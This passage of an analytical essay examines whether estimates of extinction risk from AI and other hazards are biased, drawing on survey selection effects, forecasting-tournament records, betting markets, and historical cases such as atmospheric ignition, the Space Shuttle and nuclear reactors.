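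Participants in the XPT reported some answers of this kind. One remembered people who said an event was more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible, and someone who estimated that fewer than 100 humans will ever live.

A critic can reasonably use this argument against the mean of 16.2 percent in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which was more than three times the median. But the argument only works if the scatter is error rather than knowledge that only some respondents have. It also doesn't explain the medians of 5 percent in that survey and 3 percent among the XPT's AI experts, because a median doesn't rise by much unless something pushes a large share of the respondents in the same direction.

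### Who answers

Who replies to a survey can greatly change the median estimate. If 300 of 1,000 researchers put some risk at 10 percent and the other 700 put it at 0.1 percent, the median is 0.1 percent. But if 30 percent of the more worried group reply to a survey and only 10 percent of the others do, the survey gets 90 high answers and 70 low ones, and its median is 10 percent, a hundred times higher. The mean changes much less, from about 3.1 to 5.7 percent. So the median limits the effect of a few extreme answers but may offer little protection against a sample that leans one way, at least when opinion is split into two camps.

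Kestin and Soares (2026) give an extreme example in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. In March 2026 they surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Nate Soares co-wrote. Of about 180 attendees, 89 responded both before and after the talk. They answered nearly the same question that AI Impacts had put to researchers, about extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. Before the talk, their median answer was already between 40 and 60 percent, around ten times the researchers' 5 percent. Kestin and Soares think this is partly because people had chosen to attend an event with such a title. But they had also told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and AI had advanced a good deal since 2023, so selection may not explain the whole difference.

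The XPT's participants weren't a random sample. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks unusually seriously, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. This reader suspected that the experts who agreed to spend months debating extinction with strangers were unusually open to strange ideas, and therefore more likely to accept arguments that AI is dangerous. We can't tell from these percentages how much these differences raised the experts' median.

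Selection may begin when people choose a career. Someone who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone has a good reason to study how to prevent it, and someone who thinks the danger is negligible will probably work on something else. titotal adds that safety researchers may like to believe they are saving humanity rather than just fixing software. But AI researchers as a whole may lean toward low estimates, because people who find the technology alarming may avoid building it, and those who do build it have reasons to think their work is safe. Kestin and Soares mention that career choice could lower researchers' estimates.

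Psychological biases could also push estimates in either direction. People tend to expect the future to resemble the past (normalcy bias), and they avoid distressing information (the ostrich effect), both of which would make estimates too low. Films about killer robots and asteroids make those disasters easy to imagine, which could make estimates too high. Psychologists have studied these biases in other settings, but no one has measured how much they change estimates of extinction, so listing more of them on one side doesn't help settle whether the estimates are too high.

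The institute found that participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons. This may be because some people prefer larger numbers or are gloomier, but the same pattern would appear if they had good reasons to think civilisation is fragile. The experts and superforecasters agreed about natural causes, so the experts weren't more pessimistic about every hazard.

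### Numbers that people have already heard

Most people who estimate the risk from AI have seen someone else's estimate first. titotal imagines a prominent researcher who guesses that a newly discovered danger has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. A few colleagues read this and settle on a similar number, and others then defer to what looks like a consensus. If the first guess had been 0.1 percent, everyone might have settled near that instead.

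The XPT's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5 percent. The list may have influenced the AI experts, whose first median was 6 percent, but it can't have determined people's answers by itself, because the superforecasters had access to the same material and began at 0.5 percent. One participant, who put the risk at 22 percent, suspected that the list had kept some answers lower than they would otherwise have been. The material presented estimates of around 10 percent as the pessimistic view, and people may not have wanted to seem even more extreme.

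A published figure can be lower than the estimates people would otherwise give. AI Impacts showed members of the public an argument that mentioned experts who gave extinction "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)", and the participants' estimates fell. One reader guessed that seeing the 5 percent figure had lowered their estimates. The reader also doubted that the typical person had really believed there was a one in nine chance of extinction, since the world would look quite different if so.

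Discussion had a modest effect in the XPT. Participants first answered privately. By the end of the tournament, the AI experts' median had fallen from 6 to 3 percent and the superforecasters' from 0.5 to 0.38 percent. If social pressure caused these changes, it lowered both medians. Karger warns that news during those months, when AI safety was getting more attention, could also explain the experts' change.

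The Harvard audience moved the other way. After Soares spent an hour making his case and answering questions and objections, the median estimate was between 60 and 80 percent. Nine of the 15 people who had known little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Ten people is a very small group, but the result fits the idea that people who have already thought about a question are harder to influence. Some newcomers may have found the arguments convincing, and others may have felt that a high answer was expected of them after such a talk.

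### Limits on the scale

Some survey formats don't allow a very low answer. The lowest option in the Harvard survey was "Under 5%", which Kestin and Soares counted as 2.5 percent in their averages. Someone who thought the risk was one in a million would have been counted at 25,000 times that figure. This made little difference to the Harvard average, which was about 50 percent, but it would greatly inflate the average in a survey of people who mostly thought the risk was tiny.

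Forecasting platforms can have the same problem. For years, Metaculus didn't accept forecasts below 1 percent on yes-or-no questions, and it later lowered the limit to 0.1 percent. A user who thinks a risk is one in a million therefore has to overstate it a thousandfold or skip the question. If all the unworried users skip it, the combined forecast will be even higher. Such a limit can't explain the figures from the XPT or from AI Impacts' survey of researchers, because some people in both answered exactly zero.

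## How accurate have forecasts of unlikely events been?

If forecasters overstate small probabilities in general, their extinction estimates should probably be lowered. One way to test whether they do is to collect forecasts of other unlikely events and count how many of the events happened.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, began the best-known collection of expert forecasts in the 1980s and reported the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. According to a review of his later book *Superforecasting*, the collection covered 82,361 predictions by 284 experts in fields such as political science, economics and journalism. About 15 percent of the events to which they gave little or no chance happened, and about 27 percent of those they considered sure things did not. In a Knowledge at Wharton interview about *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock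 says his major finding was that political experts are "pretty seriously overconfident".

These experts' low probabilities were too low, the opposite of what critics of extinction estimates suspect. Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment* that each expert rated three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, on a scale from 0 to 10. The ratings had to add up to 10, so the lowest answer above zero was 10 percent. Even if "little or no chance" always meant 10 percent, the events happened 50 percent more often than the experts expected.

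The result doesn't carry over to extinction, because most of the events weren't rare. If a question has three possible outcomes, an outcome picked at random has a 1 in 3 chance of happening. If a forecaster who knows nothing gives it 5 percent, the forecast is far too low. The same forecast would be 500 times too high for an event with a 1 in 10,000 chance. Ignorance and overconfidence can therefore make low forecasts err in either direction, depending on how common the events are.

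The experts also did worse than simple rules that assumed recent trends would continue. In Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the economist Bryan Caplan objects that Tetlock was too harsh on the experts. Tetlock wanted questions that experts wouldn't find silly, so he left out many that they could have answered easily. Political scientists therefore had little opportunity to show that they would correctly give an event like a coup in Switzerland almost no chance.

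### Borders and bombs

Tetlock also asked a few people about rarer events, and could not score all the answers until 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports forecasts by 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and test a weapon within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also considered 40 possible border changes through secession, war or negotiation.

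India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists, so the answer to 5 of the 42 nuclear questions, or 12 percent, was yes within 25 years. Borders changed in 9 of the 40 cases, or 23 percent. The table combines the three time spans and shows how often an event happened after someone had given it less than a 50 percent chance.

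| Subject | Forecasters | Forecasts below 50% | Followed by the event | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | Specialists | 792 | 18 | 2% |
| New nuclear powers | Others | 1,711 | 65 | 4% |
| Border changes | Specialists | 1,066 | 96 | 9% |
| Border changes | Others | 2,238 | 214 | 10% |

Most of these forecasts were well below 50 percent. The forecasters could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, and when some complained, Tetlock told them to round anything closer to zero than to 10 percent down to zero. As a result, 65 percent of all the answers, about 4,000, were zero. The table contains 393 misses in total, so fewer than one in ten of the zeros were given to events that then happened. But a zero could mean anything under 5 percent, and an upper limit of one in ten is too high to show whether the zeros were too low. The 83 misses on nuclear weapons also all come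 from three countries, so they amount to far fewer than 83 separate tests.

On average, forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, though specialists did so less than the others. They underestimated border changes, but that error was statistically significant only for the five-year forecasts. This fits the point about common and rare events, since the spread of nuclear weapons was the rarer of the two. But two subjects are too few to establish a pattern, and both base rates were above 10 percent.

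Specialists predicted new nuclear powers better than non-specialists did, after spending only about a minute on each country. One specialist wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. Specialists were no better than non-specialists at predicting border changes. Anyone deciding whether to discount or rely on experts' estimates of extinction would need to know whether forecasting extinction is more like forecasting new nuclear powers or border changes. Specialists in nuclear weapons could at least see which countries had weapons programmes and which felt threatened, but there is no equally well-tested list of warning signs for extinction from AI.

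The study also found that people's forecasts for shorter and longer periods were often inconsistent. If the periods are independent, a 10 percent chance in each five-year period becomes 19 percent over ten years and 41 percent over 25. People who gave 10 percent or more for the first five years mostly gave lower probabilities for the longer periods than this arithmetic implies. Either their first answer was too high or they didn't raise their later answers enough. Similarly, someone's probability of extinction by 2100 may be lower than their probability for this decade implies, but the mismatch doesn't show which of the two is wrong.

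Tetlock's 1997 group also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The nuclear specialists gave an average of 5 percent for the next ten years and 11 percent for the next 25, while the others gave 13 and 18 percent. Nobody had used one by 2022, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if somebody had. For the next hundred years the two groups nearly agreed, at 40 and 42 percent. Tetlock and colleagues point out that nobody will ever know whether the true risk was 5 percent a year or a billion times smaller. Even at 5 percent a year, the chance of 25 years without nuclear war is about 28 percent.

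### Forecasting tournaments

The Good Judgment Project, the research team that identified the original superforecasters, produced much better forecasts than Tetlock's earlier experts. It won a series of tournaments organised by the US intelligence agencies' research arm. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) reports that the project's average Brier scores (lower is better) were 25 to 70 percent below those of the control group and other competitors over four years and more than 400 questions.

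But the tournament was a poor test of very low probabilities, because the organisers chose questions about events they thought had a 10 to 90 percent chance of happening. Typical questions were whether Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would collapse in 2013 and how many people would die in naval clashes in the South China Sea. The organisers left out questions such as whether a nuclear war would kill more than 100 million people the next day, since nearly everyone would have got them right.

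Forecasters still gave plenty of answers below 10 percent, for instance as a deadline approached and nothing had happened. Over three years of the tournament, forecasts from thousands of people were overconfident by about 3 percentage points, and most overconfident when the forecasters were most certain. Their low probabilities were therefore probably slightly too low. Rounding the forecasts to coarser categories also made them less accurate, so the small differences between them contained real information. That was true even apart from the extreme forecasts, so it isn't evidence that anybody could tell one in 1,000 from one in a million.

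An average score can hide how well someone forecasts rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions about events that happen half the time and 50 about events that happen 5 percent of the time. One forecaster predicts the rare events perfectly but has no insight into the common ones, and gets a Brier score of about 0.125. Another has no insight into the rare events but is moderately good at the common ones, and gets about 0.1. Lower Brier scores are better, so the second forecaster ranks higher, although most people worried about disasters would prefer the first.

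A good Brier score is especially weak evidence that a forecaster's very small probabilities are accurate. If the right probability is *p* and a person says *q*, the expected Brier penalty rises by (*q* − *p*)². Saying 1 percent when the right answer is one in a million adds only about 0.0001, while saying 60 percent when the right answer is 50 percent adds 0.01. A superforecaster could overstate every one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand and still have an excellent record.

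Averaging many people's forecasts introduces another error, because the average tends to be too high for unlikely events and too low for nearly certain ones. One cause is that a forecast near zero has more room to be too high than too low. Another is that people may have different evidence. Suppose two doctors both think a patient has a 10 percent chance of having a disease, and each then runs a different, independent test that lowers their estimate to 2 percent. Their average is 2 percent, but someone who saw both results should say about 0.4 percent.

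This doesn't mean that averages of extinction estimates should always be lowered. Combining independent evidence moves an estimate further from its starting point, which was 10 percent for the doctors. If two people start at one in a million and separate evidence takes each of them to 1 percent, their combined evidence should take them to about 99 percent. In practice, people who estimate extinction risk have mostly read the same arguments, so it wouldn't be safe to raise or lower the average on these grounds.

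### The XPT's first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved, so forecasts on these shorter-range questions can be scored. They concerned AI, climate technology, and nuclear and biological weapons. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields had almost the same accuracy, and the small differences between groups weren't statistically significant. The educated members of the public did much worse, with an average score equivalent to about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants.

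Neither the individual experts nor the superforecasters beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. It may have been slightly better than predicting no change, but it didn't beat extending the trend.

The simple rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. This is weak evidence that participants' probabilities for such events were too high. A rule that predicts no change gives every new disaster a probability of zero, so it has a perfect score on any disaster that hasn't happened yet, including human extinction.

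Some unlikely events did happen, and most of the striking ones involved AI. The table shows the probabilities that participants assigned to the results AI systems later achieved on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
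| MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. That alone doesn't show that the 2.3 percent forecast was poor, since about one in 43 events given that probability should happen even if the forecaster is well calibrated. The four results together look worse. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied about a one in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about one in 500. But fast progress in AI caused all four, so they should be counted as closer to one surprise than four.

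Participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. These were forecasts of quantities rather than probabilities, but they show that participants weren't cautious about all new technology.

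The Olympiad result is evidence for the experts' view of how fast AI would improve, because they had given it almost four times the superforecasters' probability. It is much weaker evidence about whether powerful AI would kill everyone, because someone could have foreseen the gold medal and still think extinction very unlikely.

The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped that short-range accuracy would help show whose long-range estimates to trust, but so far it hasn't. Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with the probabilities of extinction they gave, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an early book on the dangers of superintelligence, will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent.

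### Long shots and rare deaths

Betting produces far more data on unlikely events than tournaments do, and bettors risk their own money. In most racing markets, they overpay for horses with little chance of winning and slightly underpay for favourites, relative to the average bet. Economists call this the favourite-longshot bias.

The economists Erik Snowberg and Justin Wolfers studied American horse races from the 1990s and found that people who backed horses at 100 to 1 or longer lost about 61 percent of their money, compared with 23 percent for people who bet at random and less than 6 percent for those who always backed the favourite. At odds of 100 to 1, a successful £1 bet returns £101, so betting on a horse breaks even if it wins about once in 101 races. A loss of 61 percent at exactly those odds would mean that the horse wins about once in 260 races.

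Part of that gap arises because the racetrack keeps a share of every bet. Adjusted for the average loss of 23 percent, the odds imply that such a horse wins about once in 131 races, roughly twice as often as it actually does. So the betting record supports the critics about the direction of the error, but this error is far smaller than a factor of thousands.

The bias may not reflect what bettors believe, since some people enjoy a small chance of a large win and will knowingly pay more than it is worth, as they do for lottery tickets. Snowberg and Wolfers thought misjudged probabilities explained the data better than a taste for risk did.

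Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, show a similar bias. Constantin Bürgi, Wanying Deng and Karl Whelan found that on Kalshi, a large American exchange, people who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost more than half their money. Prices stay too high partly because it can be hard to profit from lowering them. To bet against an event priced at 1 cent, you have to put up 99 cents to earn 1 cent. If the market won't settle for a year, a savings account paying 4 percent is a better investment, even for someone sure that the event won't happen. A price of 1 to 4 cents on a distant disaster may therefore be almost no evidence of how likely traders think it is. Metaculus users don't have to tie up money, but the site refused forecasts below 1 percent for years, so its older record can't show how accurate such forecasts would have been.

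Psychologists found a related pattern in people's estimates of past deaths. In a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues, Americans estimated annual US deaths from each of 41 causes. They overestimated rare causes such as botulism, tornadoes and floods, and underestimated common ones such as stroke and diabetes. They also gave higher estimates for vivid causes that appear in the news than for less vivid ones that killed about as many people.

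People overestimated even very rare causes of death, such as botulism, which killed only a few Americans a year in a population of more than 200 million. Although this makes the study look directly relevant to extinction, ignorance alone could produce much of the pattern. Someone with no idea which causes are common might give every cause the same number, which would be too high for the rare ones and too low for the common ones. The number they start from determines which causes they overestimate. The researchers told some people that car accidents killed about 50,000 Americans a year and others that electrocution killed about 1,000, and the second group generally gave lower estimates. The lightning example had the same kind of effect in the XPT's public survey.

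Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who wrote *The Black Swan*, doubts that such studies show people to be irrational about danger. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2020), he argues that people asked about floods or botulism may be thinking of how bad the event could be as well as how likely it is. He also points out that anyone unsure how often a rare disaster happens should allow for the chance that it is more common than it seems. The first point may well explain some answers about extinction too. If someone says 5 percent partly because the end of humanity would be so terrible, the figure is too high as a probability, even if their alarm is reasonable.

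### Taleb's objection to tournaments

Taleb makes a broader objection to forecasting records: skill at yes-or-no questions doesn't show skill at handling extreme losses. His example is a trader who thinks the market will probably rise but bets that it will fall, because a fall would be enormous. A forecasting tournament would score only the trader's prediction that the market will rise.

Some of this is simple mathematics. For quantities such as deaths in wars, the chance of exceeding a large size *K* falls roughly in proportion to *K*^−α, where the tail index α measures how quickly very large events become rare. If α is above 1, the average size of the events that exceed *K* is

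*K* × α / (α − 1).

Suppose a forecaster correctly puts the chance of a war killing more than a million people at 1 percent. If α is 2, such wars kill 2 million people on average. If α is 1.15, they kill about 7.7 million, although the forecast was equally good in both cases. If α is 1 or less, the formula gives no finite average, and Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) say in *The Probability Conflation* that this is true of wars and pandemics. The real average is finite because a war can't kill more people than are alive, but with α this low it depends mostly on the very largest wars.

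Taleb's argument is a strong objection to judging the danger of war or disease by one probability. It is a weaker objection for extinction, because an event either kills everyone or doesn't, so the chance of extinction is well defined in a way that the chance of "a serious war" isn't. But the argument still affects the intermediate estimates. A forecaster who is good at predicting whether a pandemic will occur may have no idea whether it would kill a million people or a billion.

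Tetlock and colleagues reply that they never claimed the tournaments measured such extremes. The tournaments were meant to help intelligence analysts with short-range questions. They argue that this is worthwhile, just as improving someone's eyesight by 30 percent is worthwhile even if the person still can't see a predator miles away. But they do expect the benefits of superforecasting methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, and they say that nobody, including Taleb, knows where the methods stop working, because nobody has tested it.

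Tetlock and colleagues add that Taleb can't do without probabilities either. He wants society to take precautions against dangers that could spread without limit, but he accepts that some warnings are frivolous. To identify the frivolous ones, somebody has to judge how likely each danger is. Otherwise, anyone with a frightening story could stop any technology, from genetically modified crops to particle colliders. Tetlock and colleagues also ask what an American president might have done in late 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised his estimate of the chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1 to 10 percent.

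Taleb and colleagues doubt that changing the estimated probability of a naval conflict from 15 to 17 percent would help anybody make a decision, and they ask why people who forecast so well haven't become rich from it. This is a fair objection to the value of small improvements, but the pandemic example involves a tenfold change. Both sides agree that success on questions in the 10 to 90 percent range doesn't show that an estimate of one in 1,000 is accurate.

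### How low do the records go?

These records let us judge forecasts of probabilities down to a little under 1 percent in horse racing, where forecasts at that level were about twice as high as they should have been. For politics and technology, the limit is closer to 5 percent. Tetlock's early experts could not give a probability between zero and 10 percent, and later tournaments mostly avoided questions about very unlikely events. Participants in the study of causes of death estimated much smaller frequencies, but they were estimating how often something had already happened, not predicting whether it would.

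People can get far smaller probabilities right when they know the mechanism. Ord and colleagues repeat a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, that running a lottery requires correctly predicting probabilities below one in a million. If you choose six numbers out of 59, your chance of matching all six is one in 45 million. Organisers calculate this by counting combinations, without relying on anyone's judgment, and can check it against the number of winners. Estimates of the risk of a reactor accident rely on both calculation and judgment, because engineers understand the parts better than the ways the whole reactor can fail.

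The Forecasting Research Institute's experiment with ways of asking about rare events may eventually extend the records of forecast accuracy to lower probabilities. After the XPT, Morris listed finding and validating better methods among the institute's aims. In 2025 the institute said that work on improving low-probability forecasts was coming soon, but it doesn't seem to have published results by early October 2026. Ezra Karger told 80,000 Hours that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the XPT's extinction figures could be too high or too low.

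## What happened to estimates once a hazard was better understood?

If people overstate the dangers they understand least, their estimates should fall as they learn more. Some famous estimates did fall, including the chance that a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. Others, such as the chance of losing a Space Shuttle, turned out to be far too low.

### Setting fire to the atmosphere

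In 1942 a few physicists met in Berkeley to work out how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether its heat could make the nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release more heat, which might make more nitrogen fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon headed the Los Alamos laboratory, was worried enough to travel to Michigan and tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, did some calculations. In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he recalled finding that the reaction was "just incredibly unlikely".

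The usually quoted probability, three in a million, comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

Probably no one ever calculated this figure. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that the main technical report on the question contains no probability and nothing from which to derive one. When Kent consulted Bethe through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head", and called it "far, far too large". Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023) questions how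 much of Buck's interview took place, because many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, since Compton never corrected the article. Horgan gives the odds as one in *three million*, which is nine times smaller and is probably a slip.

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote the technical report at Los Alamos in 1946. They compared the heat fusion would add to a mass of hot air with the heat the air would lose as radiation. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three based their estimate on the size of the nuclei. They found that the air would always lose heat faster than it gained it. But they conceded a "distant" possibility that the fire could spread in some more complicated way, and asked for more research.

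Other work supported the 1946 report. Five months before it, Bethe (1946) had estimated that a bomb would heat the surrounding air or water to about a million degrees, whereas the centre of an ordinary star, at about 20 million degrees, takes millions or billions of years to burn its fuel. In the 1950s physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured the fusion of nitrogen nuclei and found it less likely than the report had assumed. Batzel (1975), in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, describes a computer simulation of a 375-megaton explosion, more than seven times as powerful as the largest bomb ever tested. Although the simulation let nitrogen fuse far more easily than it really does, the reactions died out after adding less than 2.5 percent to the bomb's energy.

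Atmospheric ignition is a poor example of an inflated estimate, though critics of high estimates can fairly cite it as a danger that looked real until physicists did the calculations. They considered ignition practically impossible before the first test in July 1945. The only probability on record may be a journalist's misunderstanding, and even that figure is more than 3,000 times smaller than 1 percent, so it isn't evidence of what happens to guesses of 1 percent or more.

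### Particle colliders

In 1999 some people worried that a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, might destroy the Earth. In the scenario physicists examined most closely, the collider would create a "killer strangelet", a lump of hypothetical matter that would absorb ordinary nuclei and grow until it had consumed the planet. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to think no such thing could exist. They also had evidence from the Moon, which has survived 4.5 billion years of similar collisions caused by cosmic rays.

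A group led by Wit Busza used the Moon's survival to set an upper limit on the risk. Under the most pessimistic of its three sets of assumptions, the chance of disaster over the collider's planned ten years was at most about 1 in 10,000. A revised calculation lowered this limit to 1 in 100,000 and gave a limit of 1 in 50 billion under the most favourable assumptions.

Kent stresses that these figures were upper bounds, not estimates, so the tenfold fall doesn't mean that the first was an overestimate. The Moon's survival shows that the risk can't be much larger than the bound, but is equally consistent with a risk of zero, which is what the theory predicts. Such a bound falls whenever researchers find more data or a better argument, even if nobody's estimate of the risk changes.

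The group had originally said that even the limit of 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but removed the phrase after Kent criticised it. Another group derived a main bound of 1 in 50 million from the fact that stars aren't exploding unusually often, and called this bound "safe and stringent". Kent replied that, with six billion people alive, a risk that large would mean 120 expected deaths, and that nobody would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

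The Brookhaven collider, which started up in 2000, and the much more powerful Large Hadron Collider near Geneva have both run without causing harm. This adds very little evidence that they are safe, since even a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster would have left a 99.999 percent chance of a safe run.

### Asteroids

Kent cites an estimate that the Earth has a one in 100 million chance each year, or one in a million each century, of being hit by an asteroid 10 kilometres wide, about the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs. This is a long-run average that doesn't account for where the asteroids are now. Astronomers have since found nearly all the near-Earth asteroids of that size, and none is on course to hit the Earth in the next hundred years. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of such an impact in the next century below one in 150 million.

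The estimate fell by a factor of at least 150, but the older figure is still about right for a century picked at random. Astronomers learned that this century is safer than average, though they could have found that it was more dangerous.

The smaller asteroid 2024 YR4 shows how misleading a fall in an estimated probability can be. Astronomers discovered it in December 2024 and estimated that it was 40 to 90 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city but no threat to humanity. By late January 2025 the chance that it would hit the Earth in December 2032 had passed 1 percent. It rose to 3.1 percent on 18 February, by NASA's calculation, and fell to 0.004 percent less than a week later.

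The geometry explains the rise and the collapse. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross a line 1.3 million kilometres long, with every point equally likely. The Earth is about 13,000 kilometres wide, so if it lies on the line, the chance of a hit is 1 percent. Better observations then shorten the line to 430,000 kilometres. If the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3 percent, although nothing about the asteroid has changed. Further observations will probably shorten the line until the Earth is no longer on it, and the chance then drops to zero.

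The 3 percent estimate was therefore correct on the evidence astronomers had in mid-February. Further observations lower most such estimates to zero and raise a few to 100 percent, as biopsies do for patients with a 10 percent chance of cancer. Astronomers have seen such a rise with smaller objects. In October 2008 they spotted an asteroid about four metres wide and correctly calculated that it would hit Earth within a day. It broke up over Sudan.

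### The Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the January 1986 breakup of the Space Shuttle Challenger. He asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end with the loss of the Shuttle and its crew. Working engineers said about 1 in 100, and managers said 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at that rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

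The Shuttles made 135 flights before NASA retired them in 2011. Two flights ended in disaster, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia, a rate of about 1 in 68. The chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million if the managers' figure had been right, and about 39 percent if the engineers' figure had been right.

The managers had data on earlier failures. A range safety officer had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 24. Those were different rockets, many of them early and experimental, and Feynman allowed that careful selection of parts and inspection might bring the rate below 1 in 100. But the crude base rate of 1 in 24 was much closer to the truth than the estimate from the managers, who assumed that a rocket carrying people had to be extremely reliable.

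### Nuclear reactors

The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, was far more careful. A team led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT examined two American reactors, listed the sequences of failures that could melt the core, and estimated the probability of each from the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators. The study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

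In 1978 independent reviewers concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and they couldn't tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

The world's power reactors have now run for more than 20,000 reactor-years, so at the study's rate we would expect about one core melt. The three best-known accidents involved five (one reactor at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima), and there were also some smaller meltdowns at early or experimental reactors. Counting only those five, the observed rate is about 1 in 4,000 reactor-years, or roughly 1 in 7,000 if Fukushima counts as a single accident.

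This comparison is a little unfair to Rasmussen, because his team didn't study Soviet reactors or the risk of tsunamis in Japan. American power reactors have had one major core melt in about 5,000 reactor-years. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, there would still be a 22 percent chance of at least one melt in that time. The study may have underestimated the rate by a factor of about four, but the American record is too short to tell.

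### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb exploded at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific with a force of 15 megatons, about twice the highest yield its designers had predicted. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation*, the defence secretary called the explosion "unbelievable", and President Eisenhower admitted that it had surprised the scientists.

The bomb's fuel contained two kinds of lithium. The designers knew that lithium-6 would absorb neutrons and produce tritium, which fuses easily. They expected lithium-7, which made up more than half of the total, to contribute almost nothing. But a fast enough neutron splits lithium-7 as well, making more tritium and leaving a neutron free to cause further reactions. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew later died.

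The designers had predicted the bomb's yield without giving a probability, but anyone who trusted their prediction would have given a yield of 15 megatons a probability close to zero. The designers learned that the bomb was more dangerous than they had thought.

Bravo came from the same laboratory as the report on igniting the atmosphere and involved similar physics, but the physicists dealt differently with what they hadn't measured. In the ignition report, they assumed that nitrogen fused more easily than they had any reason to expect, and the air still lost heat faster than it gained it. The margin of safety shrank at very high temperatures, but because they had assumed the worst about nitrogen, measurements were likely to widen it, and they did. For Bravo, the designers needed the most likely yield, so they used their best guess about lithium-7. They expected it to contribute almost nothing,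 so a surprise could only make the explosion bigger.

### Why a tally of cases proves little

Estimates fell about as often as they rose in these examples, but that is not evidence about estimates in general, because the examples are not a random sample. People remember the Shuttle managers' estimate because it was so wrong, and the fear of igniting the atmosphere because it makes a good story. An estimate that turned out to be about right would not have become famous.

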